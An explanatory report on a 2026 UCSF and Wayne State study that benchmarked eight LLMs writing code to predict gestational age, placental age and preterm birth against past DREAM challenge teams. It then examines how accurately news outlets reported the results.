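# The 2026 study of generative AI and preterm birth: how it was reported and what it means for biomedical data science

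## What did the UCSF and Wayne State researchers test?

In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Wayne State University in Detroit published a test of whether AI chatbots can do the programming in medical research. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) described sets of pregnancy data to eight large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written instructions. They asked each LLM for computer code that would estimate how far along a pregnancy was, or whether it would end too early. They compared the results with the scores of human teams that had worked on the same problems in earlier scientific competitions. The best of the AI-written code did about as well as the typical team. News outlets presented this as faster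 medical discovery and as a warning to people who analyse health data for a living.

### Why preterm birth is hard to predict

Preterm birth is birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy. About 11% of infants worldwide are born preterm, nearly 15 million a year, and Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* that nearly 1 million die each year as a result. Survivors are more likely to have breathing problems, cerebral palsy, infections and blindness. The risks are greater for early preterm babies, defined in this research as those born before 32 weeks. In the United States, about 1,000 babies are born preterm each day, according to Gadye in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*, UCSF's announcement of the study.

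Doctors could act on a reliable early warning of preterm birth. They can give steroids to help the fetus mature, and magnesium sulfate before 32 weeks to protect against cerebral palsy. In women with a short cervix in mid-pregnancy, vaginal progesterone cuts the rate of birth before 33 weeks by 45%, according to *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* (Tarca, Pataki and colleagues, 2021).

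Preterm birth is hard to predict because it has many causes. In about a third of cases, doctors choose to deliver the baby early, for instance because the mother has preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) or the fetus is growing poorly. The rest are spontaneous and begin with either labour or the waters breaking. A marker that predicts one of these types may miss the others. Tarca and colleagues name a short cervix and a previous preterm birth as the two most powerful predictors of spontaneous preterm birth, but the second can't be used in a first pregnancy.

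So researchers have turned to omics data, measurements of thousands of molecules or microbes at once, such as the activity of every gene in a blood sample or all the bacteria on a swab. With that many measurements and only a few hundred women, some will correlate with early birth by chance. Data on vaginal bacteria are especially hard to analyze because two people typically share fewer than half of their microbes at the finest level of detail.

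Estimating gestational age, the number of weeks a pregnancy has progressed, is a separate problem that matters for everyday care. Doctors use the last menstrual period and ultrasound. DREAM Challenges, which organised the competitions, points out that ultrasound is costly and becomes less accurate after the first trimester. A cheap blood test that could date a pregnancy, known as a "molecular clock", would help where good early scans are scarce.

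### The three competitions

DREAM stands for Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods. In 2021, when Gustavo Stolovitzky was at IBM, Wayne State University credited him with pioneering the format. He later co-authored the 2026 study. In a DREAM challenge, the organisers set a prediction problem and publish a training set, the data a model learns from. They withhold the answers for a second group of samples, the test set. Anyone can enter. Teams submit their models or predictions, and the organisers score the results on the test set.

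The split exists because a model can score well on data it has already seen without being able to predict new cases. A model that memorised the outcomes of 300 women would be right about all 300 but no better than chance on a new patient.

In the oldest of the three competitions, which began in 2019, teams used gene activity in blood to estimate gestational age at the time of the blood draw. Adi Tarca of Wayne State led the competition, and Stolovitzky and UCSF's Marina Sirota helped design it. The data covered 735 blood samples from 149 pregnancies, with 367 samples for training and 368 for testing. The 87 teams submitted 331 sets of predictions, but only 37 teams described their methods in enough detail to qualify for the final ranking. The 2026 study did not use the competition's second part, which was on predicting preterm birth from blood.

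Adi Tarca also led the placental competition, which ran in 2024. It used DNA methylation profiles, which record small chemical marks on DNA that change as tissue ages. In *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing*, Bhatti, Sufriyana and colleagues (2025) collected 1,842 public profiles for training and measured 384 more placentas, from normal and complicated pregnancies, as the hidden test. Earlier placental clocks already worked well, including one from 2019, cited by DREAM Challenges, with an average error of 0.96 weeks. Because laboratories mostly get a placenta after the birth, these clocks are meant for studying whether placentas age too fast in conditions like preeclampsia, rather than for forecasting delivery.

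One entrant's slides give an example of the human work. In *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression*, van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann (2025) first removed about 106,000 problematic measurement sites. They then selected sites where methylation tracks gestational age, grouped similar ones together, and fed the middle value of each group into a regression, a formula that multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. One version of their model used 434 sites in 176 groups. The simple model did better than a more complex kind they also tried.

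The third competition, on vaginal bacteria, ran from July to September 2022, and Sirota was one of its leaders. One part involved predicting preterm birth, and the other early preterm birth. The training set combined nine earlier studies, with 3,578 samples from 1,268 pregnancies. The test set had 331 samples from 148 pregnancies, of which 60 ended preterm, including 13 early preterm. The turnout is unclear because Golob and colleagues report 318 teams in their summary but 318 participants in their results, while Gadye reports more than 100 groups.

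The organisers had to make the data from nine studies comparable before anyone could enter. The studies had used different laboratory methods, and in the raw data the samples clustered by method. To correct for this, Golob and colleagues placed all the bacterial sequences on a common family tree. The LLMs in the 2026 study started from tables that experts had already cleaned up in this way.

### How to read the scores

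The two age-estimation tasks are scored by root-mean-square error (RMSE), in weeks, and lower is better. If a model misjudges the ages of three placentas by 1, 1 and 4 weeks, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 16. Their average is 6, and the RMSE is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 weeks. The plain average of the errors is 2 weeks. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an RMSE from one paper can't be compared directly with an average error from another.

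Preterm birth is a yes-or-no outcome, so those tasks use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks women by risk. If each woman who gave birth preterm is paired with each woman who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the first woman the higher risk score. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The best AUROC that any LLM's code reached on preterm birth was 0.57. At that score, a model would correctly rank about 3,010 of the 5,280 pairs in the bacterial test set (60 preterm and 88 term pregnancies), compared with about 2,640 by guessing.

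The AUROC is unstable when there are few cases. If a test set has only 13 early preterm births, each accounts for a thirteenth of the pairs, so moving one of those women from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by almost 0.08.

Neither measure is reliable if there is data leakage, meaning that information from the test set reaches the model during training. This can happen accidentally. If a study took 10,000 measurements from each of 100 women, and all of them were random noise, about 100 of the measurements would look linked to preterm birth by chance at a one-in-a-hundred threshold. Suppose a researcher picked those 100 using data from all the women, and only then set 20 women aside as a test. The model would seem to predict those 20 well, because the researcher used their outcomes to choose the measurements. On new women, it would do no better than guessing. Sarwal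 and colleagues call leakage a common reason for overstated accuracy.

Repeated samples can also leak information between the training and test sets. The women in the blood competition gave about five samples each, and a model trained on some of a woman's samples could learn traits specific to her that improve its predictions on the others. Tarca and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of each woman's samples in the same set.

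### The experiment, step by step

The researchers turned the three competitions into four tasks:

- estimate gestational age from gene activity in blood
- estimate placental age from DNA methylation
- predict preterm birth from vaginal bacteria
- predict early preterm birth from vaginal bacteria

So only half of the tasks concern preterm birth, and both of those rest on bacteria.

The researchers tested eight LLMs. Four were large systems that most people would use through a website: OpenAI's 4o and o3-mini-high (the "high" means the model uses more computation before it answers), DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The other four were smaller: a reduced version of DeepSeek's model, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers ran the smaller models on their own computer, which lets sensitive data stay on site. OpenAI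 had released 4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, so both were more than a year old when the paper came out.

Each LLM then got a written prompt for the task. According to Sarwal and colleagues, the prompts specified:

- the type of data and where to find them
- the number of measurements
- the outcome to predict
- the division into training and test sets
- the measure of accuracy, RMSE or AUROC

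The code had to fit a model on the training set, apply it to the test set, calculate the score and graph the result. The LLM chose the statistical method and the software packages to implement it.

The data for the blood task, for example, are in the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive of gene-activity measurements. GEO's *Whole blood transcriptomics data in preterm birth and early preeclampsia* (2021) explains the sample labels. Gestational age is the number of days since the last menstrual period, adjusted by ultrasound where necessary, divided by seven, so a sample from day 140 has the value 20. The "Train" column contains a 1 for training samples and a 0 for test samples. Before any modelling could begin, working code had to download the data and labels, find the right columns, match each label to the right set of gene readings, and split the samples using the "Train" column.

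Gadye describes the prompts as short but highly specialised. Before any LLM wrote code, people had to make an analyst's decisions about which outcome was worth predicting, how to divide the samples and which measure to use.

The researchers asked the LLMs to write every analysis in R and in Python, which are both standard in this field. R has many tools and worked examples for biological data, including examples of loading files from GEO. The study's public code repository contains 48 programs, one for each combination of eight LLMs, three competitions and two languages, which suggests that one program covered both bacterial tasks.

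The researchers tested the LLMs in a single-shot setting, in which an LLM gets one prompt and gives one answer. If the code crashed, the LLM got no chance to repair it. This is much harsher than the way programmers usually work with these tools, which is to paste the error message back in and ask for a fix. It also differs from using an AI agent, an LLM system that runs its own code, reads the errors and revises its work over many steps. LLM output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single try can overstate or understate a model's ability. The researchers checked for this only with o3-mini-high, the top scorer, which they prompted three more times.

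The researchers then ran all the code themselves on the same Linux machine. They had already installed every package that any LLM's code required, so they disabled any lines that tried to install software. Their only other edit was to add lines to the successful programs to save the raw predictions for plotting. They fixed no errors. The datasets had no missing values, so the LLMs did not have to handle them, which is one of the more tedious parts of working with real health data.

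Two of the authors, experienced in R and Python, reviewed the output and gave each program up to five points per task:

| What the code had to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Load the data and put them in the right form | 1 |
| Train a model, apply it to the test set and calculate the score | 2 |
| Draw the required graph | 1 |
| Come within 0.02 AUROC or 0.1 week RMSE of the best model for the task | 1 |

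Each LLM could earn up to 40 points, five for each of four tasks in two languages. Four of every five points are for code that runs, and only one depends on how good the predictions are. That point compares the LLMs only with each other, since the "best model" in the last row is the best one that any LLM produced. A program could therefore earn all five points and still predict much worse than the human winners' models. The ranking mostly reflects how reliably the LLMs write code.

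The researchers compared the best LLM result on each task with the results of the median and winning teams in the original competition. The human teams had advantages in the blood and bacterial competitions, where they could typically submit three to five times, see their scores on the test set, and keep their best attempt. The bacterial teams also had several samples per woman and extra information such as race and the week of collection, while the LLMs got a simplified version with only bacterial abundances. The placental comparison was more even because neither side got any feedback from the test set.

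### The people behind it

The paper's first two authors are Reuben Sarwal, a master's student at UCSF, and Victor Tarca, a student at Huron High School in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Gadye emphasizes that this "junior research duo" built working prediction models with AI help. Three senior authors supervised the project. Sirota is a professor of pediatrics and interim director of UCSF's Bakar Computational Health Sciences Institute. Adi Tarca is a professor at Wayne State's Center for Molecular Medicine and Genetics. Tomiko Oskotsky, a physician and associate professor at UCSF, co-directs a repository of preterm birth data for the March of Dimes, a charity that helped pay for the study.

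The paper's list of contributions credits the two students and Claire Dubin of UCSF with the investigation, and the three senior authors with the idea. It credits those three with the methods, along with Stolovitzky and Gaurav Bhatti, the first author of the placental competition's paper. All five had helped run at least one of the competitions, so the test's designers knew the data about as well as anyone could.

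## What did the results show, task by task?

At estimating the age of a placenta, the best LLM-written code beat every human team. On the other three tasks it did about as well as the median team and worse than the winner. Sarwal and colleagues reported these scores:

| Task and measure | Best LLM | Median team | Best team | p value (best LLM against best team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age from blood (RMSE, weeks) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | below 0.001 |
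| Placental age (RMSE, weeks) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.02 (LLM better) |
| Preterm birth (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm birth (AUROC) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

Lower scores are better on the two age tasks, and higher scores are better on the two birth tasks. The p value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally accurate. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Sarwal and colleagues report no significance test against the median team, so the claim that the LLMs did about as well as a typical team is based on the raw scores.

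The top LLM result strictly matched or exceeded the median team on two of the four tasks, although Sarwal and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that it did so on all four. On the blood task, the best LLM was 0.02 weeks worse than the median, which is about three hours and may be rounding. On preterm birth it was 0.01 worse. Neither gap matters in practice, and in the body of the paper they write "comparable to or better than", which is accurate. In the abstract of their July 2025 preprint, they had made the stronger claim that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams", but by the published figures it did so on only one task.

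### Gestational age from blood

An RMSE of 5.42 weeks means a typical error of about 38 days, which is too large for dating a pregnancy. The code had still found some real signal, because guessing the average gestational age every time would give an RMSE of roughly 8 weeks. That estimate follows from the results of the winning team's model, which had an RMSE of 4.5 weeks and a correlation of 0.83 with the true ages.

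The human winner's model wasn't ready for clinical use either. Tarca and colleagues found that it overestimated gestational age by 3.7 weeks on average in first-trimester samples and underestimated it by about 2 weeks in third-trimester samples. They attributed these errors partly to the training data, most of which came from the second trimester.

The winning team clearly outperformed the LLMs with a fairly simple method. It condensed 6,106 genes into "meta-genes", each a weighted mix of many genes, and fed those into a ridge regression, the technique also used in the LLMs' one win. After the competition, the organisers built a smaller model with only 249 genes. Its RMSE was 5.1 weeks, which is also better than the best LLM result.

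### Placental age

On the placental task, the LLMs' code beat the best team's entry by 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours. It beat the median team's entry by a much wider margin, almost 1.4 weeks.

The p value of 0.02 makes luck an unlikely explanation for the win. But Sarwal and colleagues made four comparisons with winning teams, and a strict correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet. On the other hand, two LLMs, OpenAI's 4o and DeepSeek-R1, beat the human winner. Both wrote Python code and chose ridge regression.

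Ridge regression is a way of fitting a formula when there are far more measurements than cases. Here there were about 360,000 methylation sites and fewer than 2,000 placentas to learn from. An ordinary linear regression picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With 360,000 weights to play with, endless combinations fit the training placentas perfectly, and most of them are useless on new ones. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, so it minimises:

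sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavy the penalty is. Analysts usually choose it by trying several values on parts of the training set.

The penalty also makes ridge regression spread weight across sites that change together. Suppose two sites always have the same value, and their weights must add up to 10. Putting all 10 on one site gives a penalty of 10² = 100. Splitting the weight 5 and 5 gives a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50, so ridge regression splits it. When thousands of sites change together as the placenta ages, and each measurement has some random error, spreading the weight lets many of those errors cancel out.

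According to Sarwal and colleagues, the human winner used random forests in several stages. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether methylation at a certain site is above 60%, to match a placenta with a small group of similar training placentas. The tree's estimate is the average age of that group, and the forest averages the estimates of all its trees. This works well when the outcome depends on thresholds or combinations of factors. It is less suited to a steady change spread over thousands of sites, because each tree can only approximate a gradual change in steps. Forests also tend to overestimate the ages of the youngest placentas and underestimate those of the oldest, because averaging training ages pulls the estimates towards the middle.

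Placental methylation changes steadily during pregnancy. *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age*, a 2026 review, describes earlier placental clocks whose estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with true gestational age. Penalised linear regression is also routinely used for this kind of data. In *Immune pathways and perinatal environmental exposures contribute to epigenetic gestational age prediction*, for example, researchers used elastic net, a relative of ridge regression that can also drop sites, and kept 154 of 2,435 sites. Van Bömmel and colleagues, who entered the placental competition, also did best with a penalised linear model. So the LLMs picked a standard method that suited the problem.

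That would be a tidy explanation of the result, except that the winners describe their own model differently. Sufriyana and Su (2025), in *rplec*, the documentation for their software, state that their model came top in the competition. In the preprint of the same name, *rplec* (2025), they report an RMSE of 1.245 weeks, which matches the winning score, and they name the method as "elastic regression". It had three stages:

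- estimate the placenta's age from normal pregnancies
- correct the estimate for complications that lead to early delivery
- correct it again, depending on the age estimated so far

If "elastic regression" means elastic net, as it seems to, ridge regression outperformed a closely related method, and the weaknesses of random forests do little to explain the result. The difference could instead come from the number of sites, since the winners' model used 10,433 and the ridge model could draw on all 360,000. It could also come from the winners' extra stages, each of which can add errors. Sarwal and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. The simpler model did better, and the winners call their own model "large and complex" in a later abstract of *rplec*.

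The complexity had a purpose, though, because a model can have a small overall error and still be consistently wrong about complicated pregnancies, the ones placental clocks are mainly meant for. For example, the competition's organisers concluded in *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* that earlier reports of fast-ageing placentas in preterm preeclampsia were probably artifacts of the models. Sarwal and colleagues give a single RMSE for the ridge model across all the test placentas, which can't rule out the same fault.

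There was also little room for improvement. *Methylation profiling*, the public record of the competition's data, lists the top human model's plain average error as 0.99 weeks, about the same as the 2019 clock's error on its own data.

### Preterm and early preterm birth

Both birth predictions were close to guessing, which would score 0.5. For preterm birth, the LLMs scored 0.57 on a test set of 60 preterm and 88 term pregnancies, with a margin of error of about ±0.09 by a standard approximation. For early preterm birth, they scored 0.59, but with only 13 cases the margin is about ±0.17, so both ranges include 0.5.

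The median human team did no better, with 0.58 on both tasks. The LLMs' models were about as uninformative as most of the human ones on the birth tasks, so matching the typical team is an achievement only on the placental task, where the typical model worked.

For preterm birth, the comparison between the best team and the best LLM had a p value of 0.08, which means that if their models were equally good, a gap this large would still turn up about 8% of the time. That is too often to be confident of a difference, but it isn't evidence that the models are equal, because a test on 148 women can only pick up large differences. The best team's lead over the best LLM (0.11) was bigger than the LLM's lead over guessing (0.07).

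On early preterm birth the gap was large, 0.92 against 0.59, though the winner's method was no more sophisticated than what an LLM might write. Golob and colleagues describe it as a basic random forest with the software's default settings and no tuning. It stood out for its input data, which included the woman's race, the week of collection, several measures of bacterial diversity, and a standard classification of vaginal bacterial communities, in addition to the bacterial abundances, which were all the LLMs had.

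Some of Golob and colleagues' findings suggest that the LLMs would not have done as well even with the same data. When they removed the week of collection, the winner's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. Another strong model used a single table of bacterial abundances, with related bacteria grouped together, and performed about as well as models that used much more data. A team could therefore make good predictions from abundances alone, at least if it had several samples per woman and several attempts.

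Repeated samples may have helped more. The team that won the preterm birth task combined all of a woman's samples into one prediction and gave later ones more weight, so that a sample from week 30 counted twice as much as one from week 15. The LLMs' version of the task had no repeated samples to combine. Golob and colleagues got the best result from the bacterial data by averaging the predictions of the strongest human teams, which raised the AUROC to 0.74 for preterm birth and 0.91 for early preterm birth.

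A model with a good AUROC can't be used as a test until someone decides how high a risk should trigger a warning. Without the week of collection, the winning early preterm model ranked women's risk well but flagged none of the 13 early preterm cases at its default cut-off.

In the 2026 study, Sarwal and colleagues give winning AUROCs of 0.68 for preterm birth and 0.92 for early preterm birth, slightly different from the original competition's 0.69 and 0.87. Golob and colleagues calculated the competition scores by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the test pregnancies, in which some women appear more than once and others not at all, scored the models on each one, and averaged the results, which gave 0.688 and 0.868. The difference for preterm birth is trivial, but the one for early preterm birth is too large for bootstrapping to explain, because the average over many resamples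 should be close to the score on the original group.

A slightly different set of women or samples could explain the difference between the two figures. With 13 early preterm births, moving one of those women two-thirds of the way up the ranking changes the AUROC by 0.05. Sarwal and colleagues needed predictions from both models for the same women to run their significance test, so they may have rescored the winning model on a different set of women. They don't explain the difference in the main text of their paper. Both figures are far above the LLMs' 0.59.

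### Was the comparison with human teams fair?

The human teams had an advantage in the blood and bacterial competitions because they could submit several times, while the LLMs had a single try. Keeping the best of five scores raises a team's result somewhat even if all five models are equally good, because each score depends partly on chance.

On the placental task, the LLMs beat the human winners despite having less information. According to Sarwal and colleagues, the winners had looked up which complications the mothers in the training data had. These details were public but weren't in the competition's files, and the prompts didn't mention that they existed.

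But the headline comparison also favours the LLMs, because it compares the best of them with the median team. For each task there were 16 attempts (eight LLMs in two languages), and Sarwal and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the test scores. A like-for-like comparison would use the median attempt, which crashed on every task, since fewer than half of the 16 produced any predictions. Human teams whose code crashed could fix it before submitting, so the competition scores don't include such failures.

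Someone using LLMs in practice would probably pick one and stick with it. The natural choice would be o3-mini-high, the most reliable of the eight. But the two models that Sarwal and colleagues name as beating the human winner on the placental task are 4o and DeepSeek-R1, and in Python each of them completed only that task.

The median team may also not be representative of a professional analyst, because the scores don't measure how much experience a team had or how many hours it worked.

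### How often the code worked

Only four of the eight LLMs completed any task. Counting every combination of LLM, task and language, 21 of 64 succeeded.

| LLM | R (of 4 tasks) | Python (of 4 tasks) | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 4 | 3 | 33 |
| 4o | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| The four smaller LLMs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of 14 of 16 for R and 7 of 16 for Python, but these leave out the four LLMs that never succeeded. Across all eight LLMs, the rates are 14 of 32 for R and 7 of 32 for Python. The R total includes three programs that made predictions but failed to draw the graph.

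Most of the failures were ordinary programming errors. Some programs tried to load software packages that don't exist. Others referred to columns that weren't in the data, never joined the measurements to the sample labels, or called a modelling or plotting function incorrectly. A programmer who saw the error messages could have fixed many of these in minutes.

No LLM completed the blood task in Python, not even o3-mini-high, which completed every other task. The programs failed either to download the data from the GEO archive or to interpret the labels. Three LLMs completed the task in R. Sarwal and colleagues attribute this to Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for biology whose manuals include worked examples of loading GEO files. If they are right, the LLMs did well where their training text contained a similar example.

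In the three repeat runs with o3-mini-high, the success rate was again 87.5%, or 7 of 8 tasks. The accuracy varied more, because the LLM used different kinds of model or tuned them differently. The original score matched the average of the repeats for five of the seven completed tasks, and was better for one and worse for the other. So the scores in the main results are reasonably typical of o3-mini-high. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with 4o, so its win on the placental task comes from a single run.

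Sarwal and colleagues suggest that the smaller LLMs might have succeeded with more tries and different settings. They also note that the tasks were narrow. All the data came in tidy tables about pregnancy with no missing values, and the bacterial tasks had one sample per woman. The outcome was always either a number or a yes or no. They think LLMs may do worse on other kinds of data or when asked for more complex models.

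### Could the LLMs have had the answers?

The LLM-written programs had access to the test answers because each program had to load them to calculate its own score. A carelessly written program could easily have used them before the scoring step.

Sarwal and colleagues found no data leakage of this kind in the code from any of the four successful LLMs. This is one of the more encouraging findings, but it comes from just 21 working combinations, and the prompts specified which samples were for training and which for testing. An LLM that has to split the data itself has more opportunity to make a mistake.

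Another concern is contamination, which happens when an LLM's training text includes the test later used to evaluate it. The datasets, papers and some of the winning code from these competitions are online. Sarwal and colleagues do not report checking for contamination.

Memorised answers are unlikely to have affected the results, because the predictions came from models fitted by the programs the LLMs wrote, not from the LLMs directly. To use memorised answers, an LLM would have had to write hundreds of patients' results into its code, which is public and was typically about a page long.

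An LLM could more plausibly have remembered a successful method, or some code for loading a particular dataset. The timing allows this for the blood and bacterial tasks. Tarca and colleagues published the winning blood method in 2021. Golob and colleagues published the winning bacterial method in December 2023, and made the test outcomes and the teams' code available. OpenAI released 4o in May 2024. But if the LLMs had copied the winning solutions, they should have scored close to the winners, and on these tasks they scored well below them.

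Contamination would matter most in the placental task, because the LLMs won it, but the timing makes it unlikely there. The winning human team posted its preprint in February 2025, after OpenAI had released 4o and o3-mini, and the *Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* paper came out that August. The dates aren't conclusive, because companies update their models after release. But the LLMs' code also didn't resemble the winning entry, since it fitted one ridge regression and the human team's entry had three stages. The LLMs had probably learned from older papers that penalised regression works well on methylation data, and the human teams could have read the same papers.

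## How did news outlets report the study, and how accurately?

Most news articles about the study were reworded versions of UCSF's press release. They gave the impression that AI had beaten scientists at predicting preterm birth, but the only winning team it beat was in the competition on placental age. ZeroHedge and ScienceBlog used the paper itself and got the main result right. Live Science interviewed one of the authors and three outside researchers, but defined accuracy incorrectly. None of these outlets gave a figure for how well the AI-written code predicted preterm birth.

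### The press release

UCSF put out its release on 17 February 2026, the day the paper appeared. Gadye opened it by claiming that AI tools had analysed health data much faster than teams of computer scientists, and in some cases better. The next sentence said the task was to "predict preterm birth based on data from more than 1,000 pregnant women". Together, these sentences would lead readers to think that AI was sometimes better at predicting preterm birth, but on that task the best LLM did about as well as the median team, and both were close to guessing. Gadye never says that the task on which the AI beat the winners was placental age.

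The figure of 1,000 women also applies to only one of the three datasets, the one on vaginal bacteria. The blood samples came from 149 pregnancies.

UCSF's headline was "AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth". According to the caption under a photograph of Sirota, AI enabled the two students "to identify patterns predictive of preterm birth", which overstates an AUROC of 0.57, only slightly better than chance. A copy on the distribution site Press-News.org had a different headline, which kept the word "accurately" but didn't mention preterm birth: *With the right prompts, AI chatbots analyze big data accurately* (2026).

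Gadye is more careful later in the release, reporting that only four of the eight chatbots produced usable code and that they needed carefully phrased prompts. Gadye also warns that scientists have to watch for misleading results and that AI is "no replacement for human expertise". Most outlets repeated both these cautions and the misleading opening.

### How the story spread

SciTechDaily published its version, *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026), the same day, with the university in the byline. The article follows the release almost paragraph by paragraph, but under a new and much stronger summary, which says that AI tools "stunned researchers by building accurate preterm birth prediction models" and that this "breakthrough" could "dramatically accelerate medical discoveries". Neither the release nor the paper describes any researcher as stunned.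 The article also changed Gadye's "early test" to an "early real-world test", although the LLMs worked on archived competition data.

The idea of faster discovery then spread to other sites. *AI Chatbots Just Outperformed Human Teams in Analyzing Medical Data* (2026), a page on the news aggregator Ground News, credits SciTechDaily with breaking the news. It lists one other article, from the Dutch site Scientias.nl, whose summary suggests that the speed of chatbots could be "crucial in the fight against premature birth". Press-News.org also carried a rewritten press release, *AI Chatbots Matched Expert Data Teams on Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), with a subtitle about "compressing a two-year analysis cycle to six months". The human teams had worked for three months of those two years, and compiling and publishing the results took the rest.

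The University Network (TUN), a news site, named UCSF as its source. TUN's article, *AI Chatbots Help Predict Preterm Birth From Big Data in Minutes*, adds that similar methods could be applied to cancer, heart disease and infectious diseases, none of which appear in UCSF's release.

Digital Journal made the origin of its article harder to see. *Generative AI beats human research teams for analysing pregnancy data* has the byline of Tim Sandle, a microbiologist who is the site's editor-at-large for science news, and doesn't mention a press release. Several of its sentences are nearly identical to SciTechDaily's. Sandle also writes that it was hard to develop AI for data on the scale of every American pregnancy over some period, but the study didn't use such a dataset.

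EnTech Online, which writes about science for high school students, reported the study less accurately than SciTechDaily. SciTechDaily's headline said AI beat "human teams" at analysing medical data. EnTech Online's *AI Chatbots Beat Human Teams in Medical Data Analysis* says AI beat "human medical teams", which makes the data scientists sound like doctors. It also credits the paper to "Zhang et al.", but none of the paper's 12 authors is named Zhang.

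ZeroHedge, a financial news site, presented the study as a warning about jobs. Quotations from its article are from the blog Awesome Capital, which reposted it on 23 February as *AI Beats Human Research Teams At Crunching Medical Data* (2026). ZeroHedge begins with the possibility that AI will replace millions of jobs, and advises people who analyse complex medical data for a living that they "might want to pay attention". It offers no evidence about employment. The rest of the article summarises the paper, and does so better than any of the rewritten releases.

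ZeroHedge reported that the AI won on placental age and that on the other tasks the LLMs "generally matched the median performance of human participants". It said that half of the LLMs had failed, often because of basic coding mistakes, and that R code had worked more reliably than Python. It also repeated a concern from Sarwal and colleagues' discussion that if many researchers rely on similar LLMs, they may all end up using the same few methods.

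The ZeroHedge article has some mistakes. It wrote that the LLMs got "no special hints", although the prompts were quite specific about the data and the task. It also reported that the placental result "surprised even the researchers", but neither the paper nor the release supports this.

ScienceBlog's undated article, *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately*, is the most informative about the results. Its headline and quotations come from the release, but most of the detail comes from the paper. It gives the errors of the AI and human winners on the placental task (1.12 and 1.24 weeks) and reports that the best human teams did better than the AI on the other three tasks. It also mentions the human teams' advantages, including extra data and the chance to submit several models. It notes that three LLMs produced identical models for one task, which bears on the worry about everyone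 using the same methods. It concludes that AI won't replace the specialist but could help a capable non-specialist get started, which is a milder view of jobs than ZeroHedge's.

ScienceBlog still made errors. It attributed all the data to the 1,200 women in the bacterial studies. It also repeated the claim from the paper's abstract that the best LLM matched or beat the median team on all four tasks. That was strictly true of only two tasks, according to the published scores.

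Live Science did the most original reporting. By early April, it had published *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*, for which Patrick Sullivan interviewed Sirota. She told him the data had started out "in good shape", in tables that AI could easily read, an important qualification that the release left out. Sullivan also described a second study, in which LLMs working on their own got fewer than 40% of biomedical coding tasks right.

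The three outside researchers in the article are Ian McCulloh of Johns Hopkins University, Ethan Goh of Stanford University and Zifeng Wang, a co-author of that second study. They discuss supervision, human error and the shortage of good tests for medical AI. None comments on the preterm birth results, so even the best-reported article has no independent assessment of them.

### What each outlet told its readers

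The table compares the release with the seven main articles. The third column shows whether each outlet explained that the LLMs had matched the median team, and that the best human teams were a separate, mostly higher standard.

| Source | Half the LLMs failed? | Human yardstick | Task the AI won | Accuracy figure for preterm birth | Need for oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadye (UCSF release) | Yes | The teams in general | Not named | None | Yes |
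| SciTechDaily | Yes | The teams in general | Not named | None | Yes |
| TUN | Yes | The teams in general | Not named | None | Yes |
| Digital Journal | Yes | The teams in general | Not named | None | Yes |
| EARA's *AI chatbots aid pregnancy big data analysis* (2026) | Yes | "Data scientists" | "Birth date" (wrong) | None | Yes |
| Awesome Capital (ZeroHedge's text) | Yes | Median and best teams | Placental age | None | Yes |
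| ScienceBlog | Yes | Median and best teams | Placental age | None | Not directly |
| Live Science | Yes | The teams in general | Gestational age from epigenetic data | None | Yes |

Every outlet reported that half of the LLMs had failed, a fact that Gadye had put near the top of the release. Only ZeroHedge and ScienceBlog gave the median result, which isn't in the release.

The most serious omission is the accuracy figure, because most of these articles give preterm birth as the reason the study matters. They could have reported in one sentence that the best AI-written model scored 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. SciTechDaily could hardly have called the models "accurate" if it had included that score. ZeroHedge and ScienceBlog also left it out, although they clearly had the paper.

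### A contest that never took place

The researchers compared the LLMs' scores with the results of past competitions, but several outlets wrongly described the study as a live contest between people with AI and people without it. The last competition was in 2024, before OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025.

The mistake seems to have come from one sentence in the release. On UCSF's website, Gadye wrote that the same task went to teams of scientists and to "a team of scientists paired with AI". The Press-News.org copy has only "scientists paired with AI", which could mean any number of teams. SciTechDaily wrote that the researchers had "created a direct comparison" in which some teams relied on human expertise and others had AI assistance. Digital Journal wrote that they "assigned identical tasks to different groups". TUN called the study a "head-to-head test" but also explained that the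 competitions had come first.

A live contest also suggests equal conditions, and the human teams and the LLMs had worked under different ones.

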